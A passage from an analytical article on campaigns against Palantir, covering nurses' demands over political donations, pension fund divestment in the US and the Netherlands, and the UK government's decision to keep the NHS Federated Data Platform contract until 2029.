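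None of the three politicians whom the nurses are known to have confronted over donations is on that list. Susan Collins of Maine and Dick Durbin of Illinois are not known to have given the money away. The third, Sara Jacobs, a Democratic congresswoman from San Diego, received more than $3,500 from Mehdi Alhassani, Palantir's head of government affairs, according to National Nurses United's *Nurses, constituents demand Rep. Jacobs return donations from Palantir*. In the headline, the nurses demand that she return the money, but in the text they ask only that she stop taking more. She is not known to have done either.

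The three received about $28,000 between them, not counting the outside group that supports Collins. In the second quarter of 2026, Palantir earned that much from the US government roughly every five minutes, so returning the donations has no noticeable effect on its finances. Returning them may still matter if it makes politicians wary of being seen with Palantir, which seems to be the aim. But members of Congress who refuse Palantir's money can still vote for the budget that pays for its contracts.

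The campaign has made no progress on the more important half of its demand, which concerns Palantir's contracts with Homeland Security and the Pentagon. Both departments choose their own suppliers and answer to a president who wants more deportations. Congress could refuse to pay for the software or ban its use, but it hasn't. Since the nurses' first Palantir protest in February, both departments have taken steps to buy more from the company. National Nurses United wrote that Palantir's federal funding had "grown tremendously in just the past year".

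Collins, for example, could do far more about Palantir through the spending committee she chairs than by giving away her donations.

### The Cook County and Illinois pension funds

The Cook County pension fund's retirement board could sell the fund's Palantir shares without asking a hospital or Congress. The board approves the fund's investments. In March 2024, it committed $50 million to a property fund, according to Bailey (2024), who valued the pension fund at $12 billion. The shares the nurses want sold would be about 0.23 per cent of that.

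The union's figure of $28 million is plausible. Palantir is one of the most valuable companies in the United States, so a fund that tracked the American stock market would own a fair amount of it. If Cook County holds its shares through such a fund, selling them would be more complicated than the demand implies. The board can't remove one company from an index fund it shares with other investors. It would have to move the money elsewhere or pay for a version that leaves Palantir out.

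Selling the Palantir shares would make little difference to anyone's pension. If Palantir's share price halved, the fund would lose about 0.12 per cent of its value, and if the price doubled, the fund would gain 0.23 per cent. This weakens any argument that the board can't afford to sell. A sale would not free money for clinics or schools, as some speakers at the Chicago rally hoped, because the fund would have to put the proceeds into other investments to pay pensions. No sale has been announced.

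Husam Marajda's claim that the Illinois state pension board has tripled its investment in Palantir since 2025 could refer to the value of the holding or to the number of shares. Palantir's share price more than doubled during 2025, so the holding would have more than doubled in value even if the board had bought nothing. If Marajda meant value, most of the increase may have come from the rising share price. If he meant the number of shares, the board or its fund managers chose to buy more, which would be a much better reason to protest at its meetings. Comparing the number of shares the board held at the start of 2025 with the number it holds now would show which is true. On September 28, activists were still asking the board to sell.

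### What selling shares can do

Other funds have faced the same demand. CWA District 1, a branch of the Communications Workers of America, wants New Jersey to sell its Palantir shares because the money is public employees' "deferred wages", an argument very close to the one nurses made in Chicago. New York's city and state funds together had about $900 million in Palantir, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Pension Funds Scrutinize Palantir Over ICE Contract* (2026), and chose to question the company about its work for ICE. ABP, the largest pension fund in the Netherlands, sold its entire stake, according to NL Times' *Dutch pension fund divests from Palantir citing social responsibility* (2026).

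| Fund | Palantir holding | Known response | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook County | $28 million, by the union's count | None | Fox 32 Chicago |
| New Jersey Common Pension Fund D | Over $138 million in December 2025 | None | CWA District 1 |
| New York City's five funds | $457 million at the end of 2025 | Questioned the company | Bloomberg |
| ABP, Netherlands | €825 million six months before the sale was reported | Sold | NL Times |

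ABP is the exception. When Sludge (2026) asked eight American state pension funds in March how they reconciled their Palantir investments with their own policies on human rights and corporate governance, none said it was considering selling. Only New York State's fund said it was in discussion with the company, and it called selling "a last resort".

Even a large sale of shares does little direct harm to Palantir. When a pension fund sells, another investor buys the shares, and the company loses no money. Palantir would suffer if so many investors sold that the price stayed low, because it pays its staff partly in shares and might want to sell new ones. But New York City's figures imply a price of about $178 a share at the end of 2025, and Palantir has more than two billion shares, so the company was worth over $350 billion. Cook County's holding is less than a ten-thousandth of that. ABP's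 holding was more than 30 times as big as Cook County's, and in the quarter after ABP's sale became public, Palantir's US government revenue was 90 per cent higher than a year earlier.

The union claimed in August that protests and criticism had "threatened" Palantir's business, but those revenue figures are evidence against this. Its other claim, that the brand has become politically toxic, is easier to defend, and a sale could make the brand more so. When a cautious institution like ABP sells on grounds of social responsibility, a hospital board may start to wonder how its own contract looks. But a fund that sells gives up its shareholder votes and its standing to question the company. New York City's comptroller was able to press Palantir's board for a human rights review in February because the city's funds still owned shares.

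### The same argument in England

In England, campaigners had a date to aim at. Palantir leads the group of companies that runs the Federated Data Platform, which connects records held in separate systems across the National Health Service (NHS). NHS England committed itself to three years from March 2024, with options to extend the contract to as many as seven, according to Powell (2026), in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, a briefing for members of Parliament. It could leave in early 2027 if it gave notice by December 2026. (Campaigners put the break in February and the briefing puts it in March.)

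Amnesty International UK raised the same moral objection as the American nurses. It cited Palantir's work for ICE and the Israeli military, and said the health service's values "cannot stop at the ward door" but must apply to every contract. According to *New Health Secretary Yvette Cooper*, an open letter from the legal campaign group Foxglove, the doctors' union, the British Medical Association, told its members to limit their engagement with the platform.

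British critics have also had data to argue about whether the software works. Foxglove found that a third of the NHS trusts using Palantir's tools were carrying out fewer operations than before they started using them (Hegarty, 2026, *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*). This does not prove the software is to blame, since strikes or staff shortages can also reduce operations. Nobody has published a similar before-and-after comparison for nurse staffing at HCA.

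Two parliamentary committees recommended using the break clause. On November 16, the health minister James Frith told MPs that the government would instead keep the contract until 2029. It will start looking for a replacement in the second half of 2027 and expects the search to take 18 months. Frith called the extra two years "a bridge, not the destination" (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*). Palantir called the decision "good news for patients and for the NHS".

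Hegarty, who works for Foxglove, treated the outcome as both progress and a disappointment, which seems fair. The government extended the contract by two years out of a possible four, and campaigners had wanted no extension. They still got more than the nurses have from HCA or MaineHealth, helped by the way the NHS buys software. One public body made the decision, MPs could question it, and the date when the contract could end was publicly known. Nurses in Maine do not know when MaineHealth's contract runs out, so they cannot time their protests to a renewal.

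Palantir may not leave in 2029 either. Frith did not say whether it can bid for the new contract, and Hegarty reports that its chief lobbyist told MPs how the company would use the extra time to position itself for future work. If the search for a replacement begins in December 2027 and takes 18 months, it will also finish too late, in June 2029, about three months after a two-year extension would run out. Any new supplier would then still have to move the hospitals' data.
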